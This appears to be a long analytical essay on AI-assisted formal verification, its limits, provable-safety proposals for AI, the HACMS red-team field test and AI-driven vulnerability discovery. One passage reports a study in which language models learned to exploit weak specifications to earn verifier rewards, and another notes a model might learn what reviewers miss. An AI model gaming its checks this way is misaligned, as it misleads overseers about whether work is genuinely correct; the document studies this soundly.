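| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | about 20 person-years | The kernel does what its specification requires |
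| CompCert (2009) | about 5,900 lines of Rocq | about 32,000 | about 3 person-years | Compiled programs behave like their source |
| Move borrow checker (2026) | A model of the checker in Lean | 39,000, including definitions | 27 working days | The checker's rules are sound |
| SafeJIT (2026) | 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 | One researcher, four weeks | The program never gets stuck |
| AlphaProof Code (2026) | A small program linked with libsignal | 6.5 million | A team, four weeks | Four security properties, under cryptographic assumptions |

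### Code that is still hard

AI systems now have little difficulty proving short, self-contained programs correct. VeriContest is a benchmark of programming-contest problems with solutions in Rust. Its creators found that even the best models struggled to produce the proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents with access to Lean have since proved every theorem in it, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Even Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a low-effort setting proved the fifty hardest. The company behind the result verifies code for customers, so it has an interest in reporting success, but it admits it does not know how much will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

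The results on systems software are worse. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent for Rocq on 280 proof obligations from C programs. Eighty came from code in the Linux kernel, including `memmove`, which has to copy memory correctly even when the source and destination overlap. The other 200 were the largest in a collection from a software-verification contest. ProofCoder proved 60% of the 280 in its best configuration, while the best earlier system, AutoRocq, proved 47% at about twice the cost.

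Some of the remaining 40% may be impossible to prove. The contest obligations come without known proofs, and earlier systems had solved only 88 of the 200. A mistake in the program or its annotations can make an obligation false, as the missing length check did, and a failed search does not show whether the obligation is false. The 60% is therefore a lower bound on the share of provable obligations that ProofCoder can handle, and it is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a larger budget.

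Proof attempts can fail for mundane reasons. One obligation, much like the loop invariant for `copy_message`, involved separate cases for the earlier elements of an array and the current one. AutoRocq split the cases correctly but got stuck on the current element. The fact it needed was already among its assumptions, but under a defined name. AutoRocq had looked up the definition but never substituted it for the name. ProofCoder read the error message, made that substitution and finished the proof.

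Concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once, are harder to verify because a proof has to cover every way the threads' steps can interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. If the message length were in shared memory, another thread could change it from 16 to 20 just after the routine had checked it, and the assumption `h₂` would no longer hold when the copy ran. The 2009 proof of seL4 avoided most of this difficulty by covering only a single processor. Small concurrent systems can now be verified. Ebner reports that Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich verified the compiled version of xv6, a teaching operating system, in a logic designed for concurrent programs, and that AI agents did most of the proof work.

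Large programs that change often may be the biggest obstacle. Afonso and colleagues point out that a change to a program or its specification can invalidate existing proofs. Proofs about compiled code are especially vulnerable, because a new version of the compiler can alter thousands of instructions even if the source stays the same. AI agents could redo those proofs, and people would have little new to read as long as the specification didn't change. Whether this would be affordable for a program that changes every week depends on the computing costs, which Google has not published. Chaudhuri told Wired that his team is still a long way from doing this for all the world's software.

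## What a proof of correctness leaves out

A verified program can still fail, because a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of the program running on a mathematical model of a machine. The claim {P} C {Q} covers the real program only if the real machine behaves like the model and the software around the program satisfies the precondition P. Even then, users get what they wanted only if the postcondition Q describes it.

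### Arithmetic on a real machine

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats this on the other half. If `low` and `high` are the first and last positions that remain, this line of Java finds the middle:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

In his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a program with an equivalent line correct and then tested it. Such a proof needs the midpoint to lie between `low` and `high`. In Lean, that obligation and its proof look like this:

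```lean
example (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  omega
```

The proof works because a `Nat` has no upper limit. A Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries and the number being searched for is in the second half. After one round, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but the machine computes −2,044,967,297. Half of that is −1,022,483,648. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the program crashes.

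The bug went unnoticed for two decades, as Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra*. Bloch, a software engineer at Google, had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years before breaking somebody's program. Bentley's tests could hardly have caught it, because it appears only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s.

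One remedy is to calculate `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`. Bloch also suggested a fix for C programs, but he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard does not guarantee what happens when such a sum overflows. Like the original program, his first fix relied on a wrong model of the language.

Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. They can also state the theorem with the machine's 32-bit integers instead of `Nat`. The obligation above is then false, and the failed proof would have exposed the bug. Proofs about compiled code have to use fixed-size numbers anyway, because processors do.

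Even an expert's model of a machine can be incomplete. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes such a gap in CompCert, the verified C compiler. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that no PowerPC can run. The assembler, an unverified program that handles the compiler's output, rejected them.

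### Leaks through the hardware

Some of a processor's behaviour never appears in the result of a calculation, and most models omit it. These two lines of C read an entry from a buffer only after checking that the position is valid:

```c
if (i < cap)
    y = table[4096 * buf[i]];
```

If `cap` is slow to arrive from memory, a modern processor predicts the outcome of the check from earlier cases and runs the next line before the check finishes. An attacker can exploit this by supplying valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then supplying a position beyond the buffer, where the program keeps a secret.

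Suppose the secret byte is 83. The processor guesses wrongly, reads the byte and loads entry 4096 × 83 of the table. When `cap` arrives, the processor detects the mistake and discards `y`, but the table entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The entry for 83 is the fastest to read, which reveals the secret.

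This is one form of Spectre. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated practical attacks of this type and found the weakness in Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are used in billions of devices. A proof that the two lines never read outside the buffer remains valid, because in the usual model a discarded calculation leaves no trace.

Researchers can add the processor's guessing to the model. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) did this and proved one defence correct within the extended model. But it also concluded that, on the hardware of the time, untrusted code could read everything in the memory it shared with other code, and that nobody had a complete software defence.

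This gap is harder to close than the one in binary search. The limits of a Java `int` are documented, so anyone who remembers them can include them in a proof. Nobody has a complete list of the physical effects that might reveal what a chip is calculating, and a model can include only the effects that somebody has thought of.

### Bugs around the verified code

Verified code also has to exchange data with networks and disks, usually through a thin layer of ordinary code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system of this kind keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a protocol to stay in agreement. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and ran it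 while a test program duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it arrived in several |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
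| Verification tools | 3 | A tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

A false precondition undermined Chapar's proof. The protocol assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. The bug in IronFleet's verification tool was worse because it made every program pass, including one that asserted `false`.

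The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In four widely used unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs that users and developers reported in one year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger, had many more users and were not searched for bugs in the same way.

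They attribute the result to redundancy. A fault gets past verification only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and somebody makes a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. In an invented example, if one component in ten has a coding mistake and the specification misses one such mistake in fifty, only one component in 500 is faulty after verification. Redundancy helps less if the same person writes the code and the specification, because a misunderstanding of what users need may end up in both.

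Tests of C compilers had already shown a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

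CompCert was among them. This function should always return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1 and −1 is smaller than both:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert's version returned 0. That bug and five similar ones were in the compiler's unverified front end, which reads the source code. Six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong-code bugs in its verified middle section. The same tests found 49 bugs in GCC's middle section and 75 in LLVM's, the two main open-source compilers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

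A proof about a protocol can also fail to cover the app that people use. WhatsApp runs its own modified version of libsignal, the code that Google DeepMind's agents had partly verified. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, recorded the cryptographic operations of WhatsApp Web and Signal Desktop as they ran, and used a program to check whether each run fitted a formal model of the protocol. The runs fitted, but the two apps needed different models because WhatsApp's version departs from the original in ways that nobody had documented. A proof about libsignal therefore does not automatically apply to WhatsApp. Monitoring takes less work than proof (three person-weeks for WhatsApp), but it misses side channels such as Spectre and mistakes in code that does not run during the test.

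Said and Morio also confirmed a known limit on post-compromise security, the property that new messages become safe again after a thief loses access. Two phones may keep several encrypted sessions for what their users see as one conversation, and the rules for managing those sessions can prevent the whole conversation from recovering, even when a theorem about one session is true.

### Where human intentions enter

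Deciding whether a security property should cover a session or a conversation requires knowing something about users. How much a specification's author has to know about people varies widely:

| Specification | What its author has to know about people |
|---|---|
| The program never accesses memory it should not | Nothing |
| The search finds the number if it is in the list | Nothing |
| The program computes SHA-3 as the published standard defines it | Nothing, once people have agreed on the standard |
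| An eavesdropper cannot learn the secret from the handshake | What attackers can see and do |
| Only authorised staff may see this record | Who counts as staff, who may authorise them and what to do in an emergency |
| The news feed does not harm its users | What is good for people and how they react to what they read |

Take the hospital record. A first attempt at the rule might be

Reads(u, r) → Employed(u) ∧ Treats(u, patient(r))

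Suppose a hospital specifies that only hospital staff who are treating a patient can read that patient's record. A program that refuses everyone satisfies this rule, so the hospital also needs a rule that staff treating a patient can always open the record.

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at night and no doctor is yet listed as treating her. Under the first rule, the doctor who runs to help cannot check her allergies. If the hospital adds an exception for emergencies, it has to decide who may declare one and who reviews it the next day. The rule also depends on whether the staff list is up to date. The program checks only that list, so a nurse who resigned on Friday may still count as employed until someone edits it on Monday.

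None of this makes the proof harder. A prover would treat Employed and Treats as arbitrary relations, and would find the same proof if the rule called them E and T. Cedar, an authorisation language that Amazon Web Services has verified, already works much like this. Organisations use it to write rules about who may do what. The proofs can give an organisation confidence that the software applies its rules as written, but the organisation still has to choose the rules.

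For some products, even the people in charge could not state the rules for correct behavior. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) notes that correctness is harder to define for programs such as social media services than for mathematics. Cade Metz, who reported the article, adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong when people start using an application.

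A prover without human models could therefore do everything in the first three rows of the table on its own, once somebody had written the statement. In the lower rows, it could still do the proofs, but a growing share of the work would be deciding what to prove, as it was for the Signal team.

### When an AI system writes the specification

People could also give this work to an AI system. But to anticipate the unconscious patient and the nurse who resigned, the system would need a good model of how hospitals work and what their staff and patients expect. Having AI write specifications therefore tends to reintroduce models of people, except for properties like those at the top of the table.

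A team could still use a separate prover that knew little about people. A general model could draft the specification, people could review it, and the prover could then find the proof. But a good proof would not make up for a bad specification, so the audit would be only as independent as the review. As with the transit design, the general model might learn what reviewers are likely to miss, though the specification would be far shorter to read than the whole proof.

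An AI system can exploit a weak specification without understanding people. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers do the routine parts of a proof. The models' reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this increase was misleading, because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

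If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work in response to the verifier's messages. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the first score came from cheating.

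### Testing a specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein run the verification company Proofcraft, and Klein led the verification of seL4. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who use AI to automate specifications may get a false sense of security. The same article reports that Will Wilson's company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further flaws in the code.

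Antithesis sells software testing, so Wilson has an interest in the limits of proof. It is also unclear from his experience whether the flaws were in the verified code, the specification or the surrounding software, though Fonseca's results make the surrounding software a plausible guess. Antithesis describes another common problem in programs based on Raft, a protocol for keeping several computers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers write the code by hand, and the code depends on their own assumptions. A proof about the code itself would remove that problem, though not the others.

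Teams can do a lot to check a specification before they rely on it. Donaldson recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including with random inputs, a method he has spent much of his career using on software. Amazon's engineers have tested Cedar's Lean specification against the program their customers use, where any disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong.

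Another method is to put a bug into the program on purpose, as the Signal team did, and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues had earlier changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests. Computers often resend a request when they get no reply, so a bank server with this change might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's proof still succeeded, which showed that its specification did not require the program to ignore repeated requests.

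This method can work without anyone remembering the right bug. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disabled random pieces of chosen functions and reran the proof. Depending on the function, it took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the protection against repeated requests but still passed verification. Doing this for a large system would once have taken a lot of work, but it suits an AI prover well, because the prover could repair the proof after each harmless change and report the changes that it could still prove correct.

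People would have to judge those reports. IronFleet's developers did not consider their omission a bug. They said they had known about it, that their definition of the guarantee did not cover repeated requests, and that the application using the server could handle them. Fonseca and colleagues called it a bug because most applications expect the server to handle repeated requests. A machine had found the difference between the program and its specification, but whether it mattered depended on what users could reasonably expect.

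A second specification by a different author would also help. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification should write the tests for it. A prover could search for a case where the two specifications differ, such as a night nurse opening a record, and the hospital could decide which answer is right. Most people would find that easier than reviewing a page of logic. This applies Csmith's method to specifications and has the same weakness, which is that it misses any mistake both authors make. Two drafts from one AI model could easily share a misunderstanding.

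Reuse may help most in the long run. Many projects can use the same specification of SHA-3 or of a processor, and each project gives people another chance to find mistakes in it. Fonseca and colleagues expect this to happen naturally as verification spreads. Reuse works best for the upper rows of the table, because every program that computes SHA-3 should compute the same thing, while two hospitals may have good reasons for different rules.

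### Proving that AI is safe in the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than software. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can control very powerful AI only if mathematical proof constrains it. They imagine hardware that will not run a program or carry out an action without a proof that it meets certain requirements. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes whether an AI system meets the specification in that model.

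The guarantee need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. If ε is the limit proved within the model and δ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proof limits the probability of harm in the model to one in a million (ε), but there is a one in a hundred chance (δ) that the model omits something important. The limit on the probability of harm in the real world is then only about 1%. A better prover can reduce ε, but reducing δ takes measurements and scientific knowledge.

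In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. At best, proofs could offer guarantees about rough approximations of the world. These guarantees would also depend on accurate information about the world's initial state, which no proof can supply.

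A team could verify that the software in a machine that prints DNA never lets it print a sequence from a fixed list of dangerous ones. To prove that the machine never prints anything that could start an epidemic, the team would need a far better model of cells and immune systems than biology now has. The team would also need to predict what people would do with the DNA, such as whether a laboratory would lock it away or a buyer would release it.

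Engineers design processors to follow a manual, so a model based on the manual is usually very accurate, despite Spectre. Nobody designed cells or societies to follow one. The earlier examples in this section are all systems that people built, and even their models left out duplicate messages and the cache.

Social safety also conflicts with avoiding human models. A world model that predicts how people react to an AI system's actions is a human model, and so is a specification of which reactions are acceptable. Keeping them outside the prover, in a form that people can inspect, might make them less dangerous than the hidden knowledge in a general language model. But whoever runs such a scheme would still need an accurate account of how people behave and what they want.

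Defenders of provable safety can answer that even without a theory of epidemics, they can prove a narrower condition that makes the disaster less likely, for example that the DNA printer runs only approved software and accepts only orders with a valid digital signature. Such conditions are much easier to model, but people still have to decide which software and orders to approve, and make sure that no one opens the machine and rewires it. I think this is a useful safeguard, but it is a much weaker claim than a proof that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe.

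Work under way in 2026 is closer to this narrower aim. In May the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited researchers, through its Safeguarded AI programme, to use AI and formal methods for cybersecurity. Donaldson reports that funded teams must build security-critical software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. In its call for proposals, ARIA summarises the reasoning as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Tan's work at MIT, which Tegmark supervised, is also on verified software. In May his results were still weak on a benchmark from curve25519-dalek, the library that CryptoProver later verified.

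Donaldson's own ARIA project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many customers at once. A flaw there could leak one customer's data to another or take the service down. The specification is unusually clean for such a large system, because a language model's next word comes from a precise mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The software has to compute that function correctly, even when it takes shortcuts to run faster. A proof that it does so would apply equally to a model that gives good advice and to one that deceives its users, because the specification does not cover what the words mean to the people who read them.

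## What verified software would do for critical systems

Verified software protects a critical system only once it is running there. A hypothetical power company has 400 substations, each with a small computer that opens and closes circuit breakers on orders from a control room. Attackers who took over enough of these computers could black out a region. To prevent this with verified software, the company would have to choose what to verify, specify how it should behave, prove that it does, install it in place of the current software and keep the proof valid when the software changes. AI has made the proof much easier to produce, but most of the other work still depends on the people who own, run and regulate the equipment.

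### From a proof to a substation

A company can't verify all its software and doesn't need to. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, recommend starting with components that protect whatever people build on them, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Their example is cars, which at the time had 30 to 100 computers each. In 2010 researchers found that every computer in a car could reach every other one. A year later they took over a car in four ways without touching it, including through its Bluetooth link and a doctored song on a CD. Verifying the CD player would have blocked only one of these attacks, but a verified barrier in front of the brakes could have protected them from both the CD player and the Bluetooth link.

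In a substation, the best candidate for verification is the program that determines whether a command is carried out. An AI system can help trace what this program connects to, but the power company's engineers have to say which breakers the region cannot do without.

Next, somebody has to write a specification of what the program should do, for instance that a breaker moves only on a properly signed order. Fisher and colleagues recommend writing a new program together with its proof rather than verifying existing code, because verifiers of existing code first have to work out from the code and its documents what it is supposed to do. AI systems can draft the specification, but people who know the substation still have to review it.

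Writing the proof used to be the main obstacle. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. As the Signal proofs showed, AI agents can now do in weeks the kind of work that used to take these experts years.

Installing the result is much slower. A new program has to work with everything the old one did, including equipment whose makers may no longer exist. Lean's developers report that a general AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean on its own and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original file. The new version also passed the test suite, which is better evidence that it could replace the old one, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem too.

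Old hardware may not be able to run the new program. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which engineers had to give a small drone a more powerful chip before they could rewrite its software. The power company might have to send people to 400 sites and switch off part of each one while they work. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile phone link, which led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

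Regulators and cautious owners add further delay. Aviation software has to meet a certification standard, DO-178, which also applies to the compiler. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports that Sage Briscoe, who runs the US Energy Department's AI security programme, says energy companies have to assess whether any new software would give attackers another way in. A proof could supply some of the evidence that certifiers and owners want, though a regulator has to agree to accept it. Fisher and colleagues suggest moving some of the money for certification into verification.

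Owners may also worry that verified software is slower. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 7% to 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, at its first two levels of optimisation. But verified software can also be faster. Lean's developers describe a verified program that Amazon uses to add random noise to private data in one of its cloud services. It is more than twice as fast as an existing library on one of its main tasks.

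After verified software is installed, an update to the program can break its proof, and so can a new version of the prover. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a program for moving data in memory that Ochem had verified seven years earlier. The newest tools could no longer check its proof, and he expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour after a few hints. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells the tools. This was also an easy case, because his program was already correct. Microsoft's SymCrypt is a harder case, because its programmers keep rewriting it for new processors. Lean's developers say that the proofs adapt, and they quote Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying that the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

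Verified software may still be slow to update, even if proofs become easy to produce. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has verified its cryptographic library but has to be conservative about changing it because audits take so long.

### The HACMS field test

The main field test of verified software is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its aircraft team worked on a small quadcopter drone and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. Computerworld reported that the team's project cost US$18 million over four and a half years.

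DARPA had a red team, a group of professional attackers, try to break into the aircraft before the work started and after each of its three phases. The red team had the source code and the design documents, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members also sat in on design meetings. DARPA allowed only remote attacks because physical attacks are hard to carry out on many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

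Before the work started, the red team took over the drone in flight. The team made the drone ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the drone's software in a language that rules out memory errors. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and lacked a few features of the old one. They proved that it never misuses memory, that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The last proof doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker could still block commands by jamming the radio. The red team spent six weeks on the new drone and could not break in.

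The second phase was more realistic, since few owners can replace all their software. The researchers used the verified seL4 kernel to split the drone's mission computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, to simulate an attack that had already partly succeeded.

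After six weeks, the red team could not get out of that partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, the team attacked from inside the drone during flight. The attack destroyed the camera software, but the drone kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides every other command if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

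These results are strong evidence that engineers can protect an existing machine without verifying all of it. Fisher and colleagues compare the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations. How much the proofs contributed is less clear, because the researchers also added checks on who had sent each message, separated the camera from the controls and changed the programming language, and DARPA did not test an aircraft with the same design but no proofs. The red team also had only six weeks, much less time than a hostile government could take, and did not have the AI systems of 2026.

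DARPA later put the drone through a less controlled test, inviting attendees of the hacking conference DEF CON to attack it in August 2021. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group developed seL4, reported that their attacks failed.

Even so, adoption has been slow. Congress told the Pentagon to study the methods of HACMS in the John S. McCain defence act. Years later, Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reported that DARPA was still pressing the armed forces to use its tools. The armed forces had paid for the research, and attackers had publicly failed to defeat it, so a lack of proofs cannot fully explain the slow adoption.

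### How intrusions begin

HACMS tested attacks on software, but many intruders don't need a software flaw. Two large collections of real cases show how often intruders use one. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the investigations that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, carried out in 2025. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for intrusions into cloud systems, the rented computers in large data centres.

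| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Cloud cases, from SecurityWeek | Could verification close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% | Often |
| Deceived staff | 22% | 17% | 38% | Rarely |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | Rarely |
| Suppliers | 48%, overlapping with the other rows | 5% | 17% | Sometimes |
| Insiders | Not counted as a way in | 6% | 14% | Rarely |

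In the row for deceived staff, Verizon's 22% combines phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%), in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Mandiant's figure combines email and voice phishing. Mandiant's remaining cases include intrusions that began with access another group had already gained.

Mandiant and Verizon collect their cases differently, but both find that about a third of intrusions begin with a software flaw. Verified software could therefore prevent at most about a third of intrusions at the point of entry. The real figure would be lower, because many flaws are in large business applications that nobody is likely to verify soon.

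How much verification helps also depends on what people choose to prove. Two of the three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most were failures to check who was making a request or what that person was allowed to do. A proof that a program never misuses memory would not have caught them, but a theorem like the one showing that the drone ignores messages without the right credentials might have.

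Many owners would benefit from never having to install the fix. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think slow patching did more than AI to make software flaws the most common way for attackers to break in. If they are right, owners could get part of the benefit of verified software by installing fixes sooner.

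The share of intrusions that begin with a flaw can also understate the value of verification. An attacker who gets in with a stolen password still has to move from one part of the system to another, and verified isolation can stop this, as it did when the red team started inside the drone. Passwords and permissions still matter a lot here, though. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* says that weaknesses in how organisations manage identities played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations.

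The benefit of verified software would differ between hospitals, data centres and power grids. In healthcare, Verizon traced 20% of breaches to software flaws, 14% to phishing and 11% to stolen credentials, and it described mistakes by staff as a chronic problem. A hospital with perfect software would therefore still have most of its breaches. Verification would prevent an even smaller share of intrusions in the cloud, where only 6% started from a flaw, although one reason may be that cloud companies already fix their own software quickly. For utilities, Verizon reports espionage as a motive in 71% of breaches, and a government spying on a power company can keep trying different ways in.

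### Several ways in, or only one

An invented example shows why closing some routes may help less than it seems to. Suppose an attacker has five independent ways into a company, and each works with probability 20%. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If verified software closes two routes completely, an attacker's chance of getting in falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

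The attacker may also put the saved effort into the remaining routes. If this raises each route's chance of success from 20% to 30%, the total is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, almost what it was originally. These calculations also assume that the routes are independent. If all five depended on the same weakness, such as a careless IT department, they would succeed or fail together. The total would then be 20%, and closing two routes would not change it.

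An attack is much less likely to succeed when it has to pass through a verified component. Suppose the attacker still has a 67% chance of getting into the company's ordinary computers, but can reach the breakers only through a verified gate that fails once in a hundred attempts. The chance of reaching the breakers is then 0.67 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. The aircraft was designed this way. The red team had full control of the camera, but could reach the flight controls only through seL4.

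This works for a substation only if the gate can detect a bad order. The gate has to carry out orders from the control room, and an attacker who deceives an operator there can send orders with valid signatures. The company could add a rule like the helicopter's geofence, such as that no order may open more than three breakers within a minute. The rule would hold even against a disloyal employee, but operators may need to open ten in a real emergency, so the company would have to decide which danger is worse.

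The method is even weaker for hospital records, because thousands of people have to read them every day, and each has a password that gives access to them.

Hardening software pushes attackers towards deceiving people. This matters for the proposal to build provers that know little about people, because its supporters worry about AI systems that are good at such deception. Even if a power company's software were perfect, an AI system with a detailed model of a tired night-shift operator could easily attack the company by deceiving the operator.

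### Attack and defence

An AI system that can prove programs correct can usually also find their flaws. When a proof obligation is false, a defender can use the failed proof to see what to repair, and an attacker can use it to see where to look. Finding such flaws requires no knowledge of people, as with the bugs in Lean's kernel. A defender has to establish every obligation to prove a program correct, but one false obligation may be enough for an attacker.

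AI systems became very good at finding software flaws in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. It added that progress was now limited by the work of confirming, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

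Anthropic's figures for open-source software support this. By 22 May, according to a company statement quoted in Openwall (2026), it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97, about 6%. For high and critical flaws, longform.social gives 530 disclosures and 75 fixes, about 14%. Some volunteer maintainers of these projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes and were also handling a large number of poor AI-written bug reports. These were early counts, and many of the flaws had only just reached maintainers.

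In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures. He accepted that the model was finding flaws, including dangerous ones, but thought it odd that hardly anyone had fixed them. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Outside confirmation would be useful because Anthropic sells the model.

The argument that defenders will eventually win depends on proving that a program has no flaws of a given kind, rather than only fixing the ones they find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program contains 1,000 flaws of one kind and defenders find and fix 950. If attackers have an independent 10% chance of finding each of the remaining 50, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. A proof that the program has no flaws of this kind would leave attackers none to find, however good their AI becomes. The proof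 remains valid as long as the program doesn't change and the proof's assumptions about the hardware hold. Attackers could still exploit kinds of flaw that the theorem doesn't cover, but defenders could prove further theorems to rule out more of them.

Defenders also have advantages in the search. They have the source code and the designers' notes and, unlike attackers, they can change the program until a proof succeeds.

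Some of this benefit doesn't require a prover. Modern languages such as Rust already prevent most memory errors, but using one means rewriting the old program. Lean's developers say that about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software come from "unsafe" code, in which the programmer has turned off some of the compiler's checks. A team at Google is building a tool, Anneal, with which programmers or AI agents can prove in Lean that such code is safe. A prover therefore helps most with the memory errors that a safer language can't prevent. A safer language helps much less with errors such as obeying an unauthorised order, so a proof is more useful for those.

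Attackers may gain during the transition because owners take a long time to install new software. If one serious flaw becomes public each week and a company takes six weeks to fix each, it has about six unfixed flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a week and the company is no faster, it has about sixty. Attackers can even use a flaw before it becomes public. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that they now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its fix comes out. A fix can also help them, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

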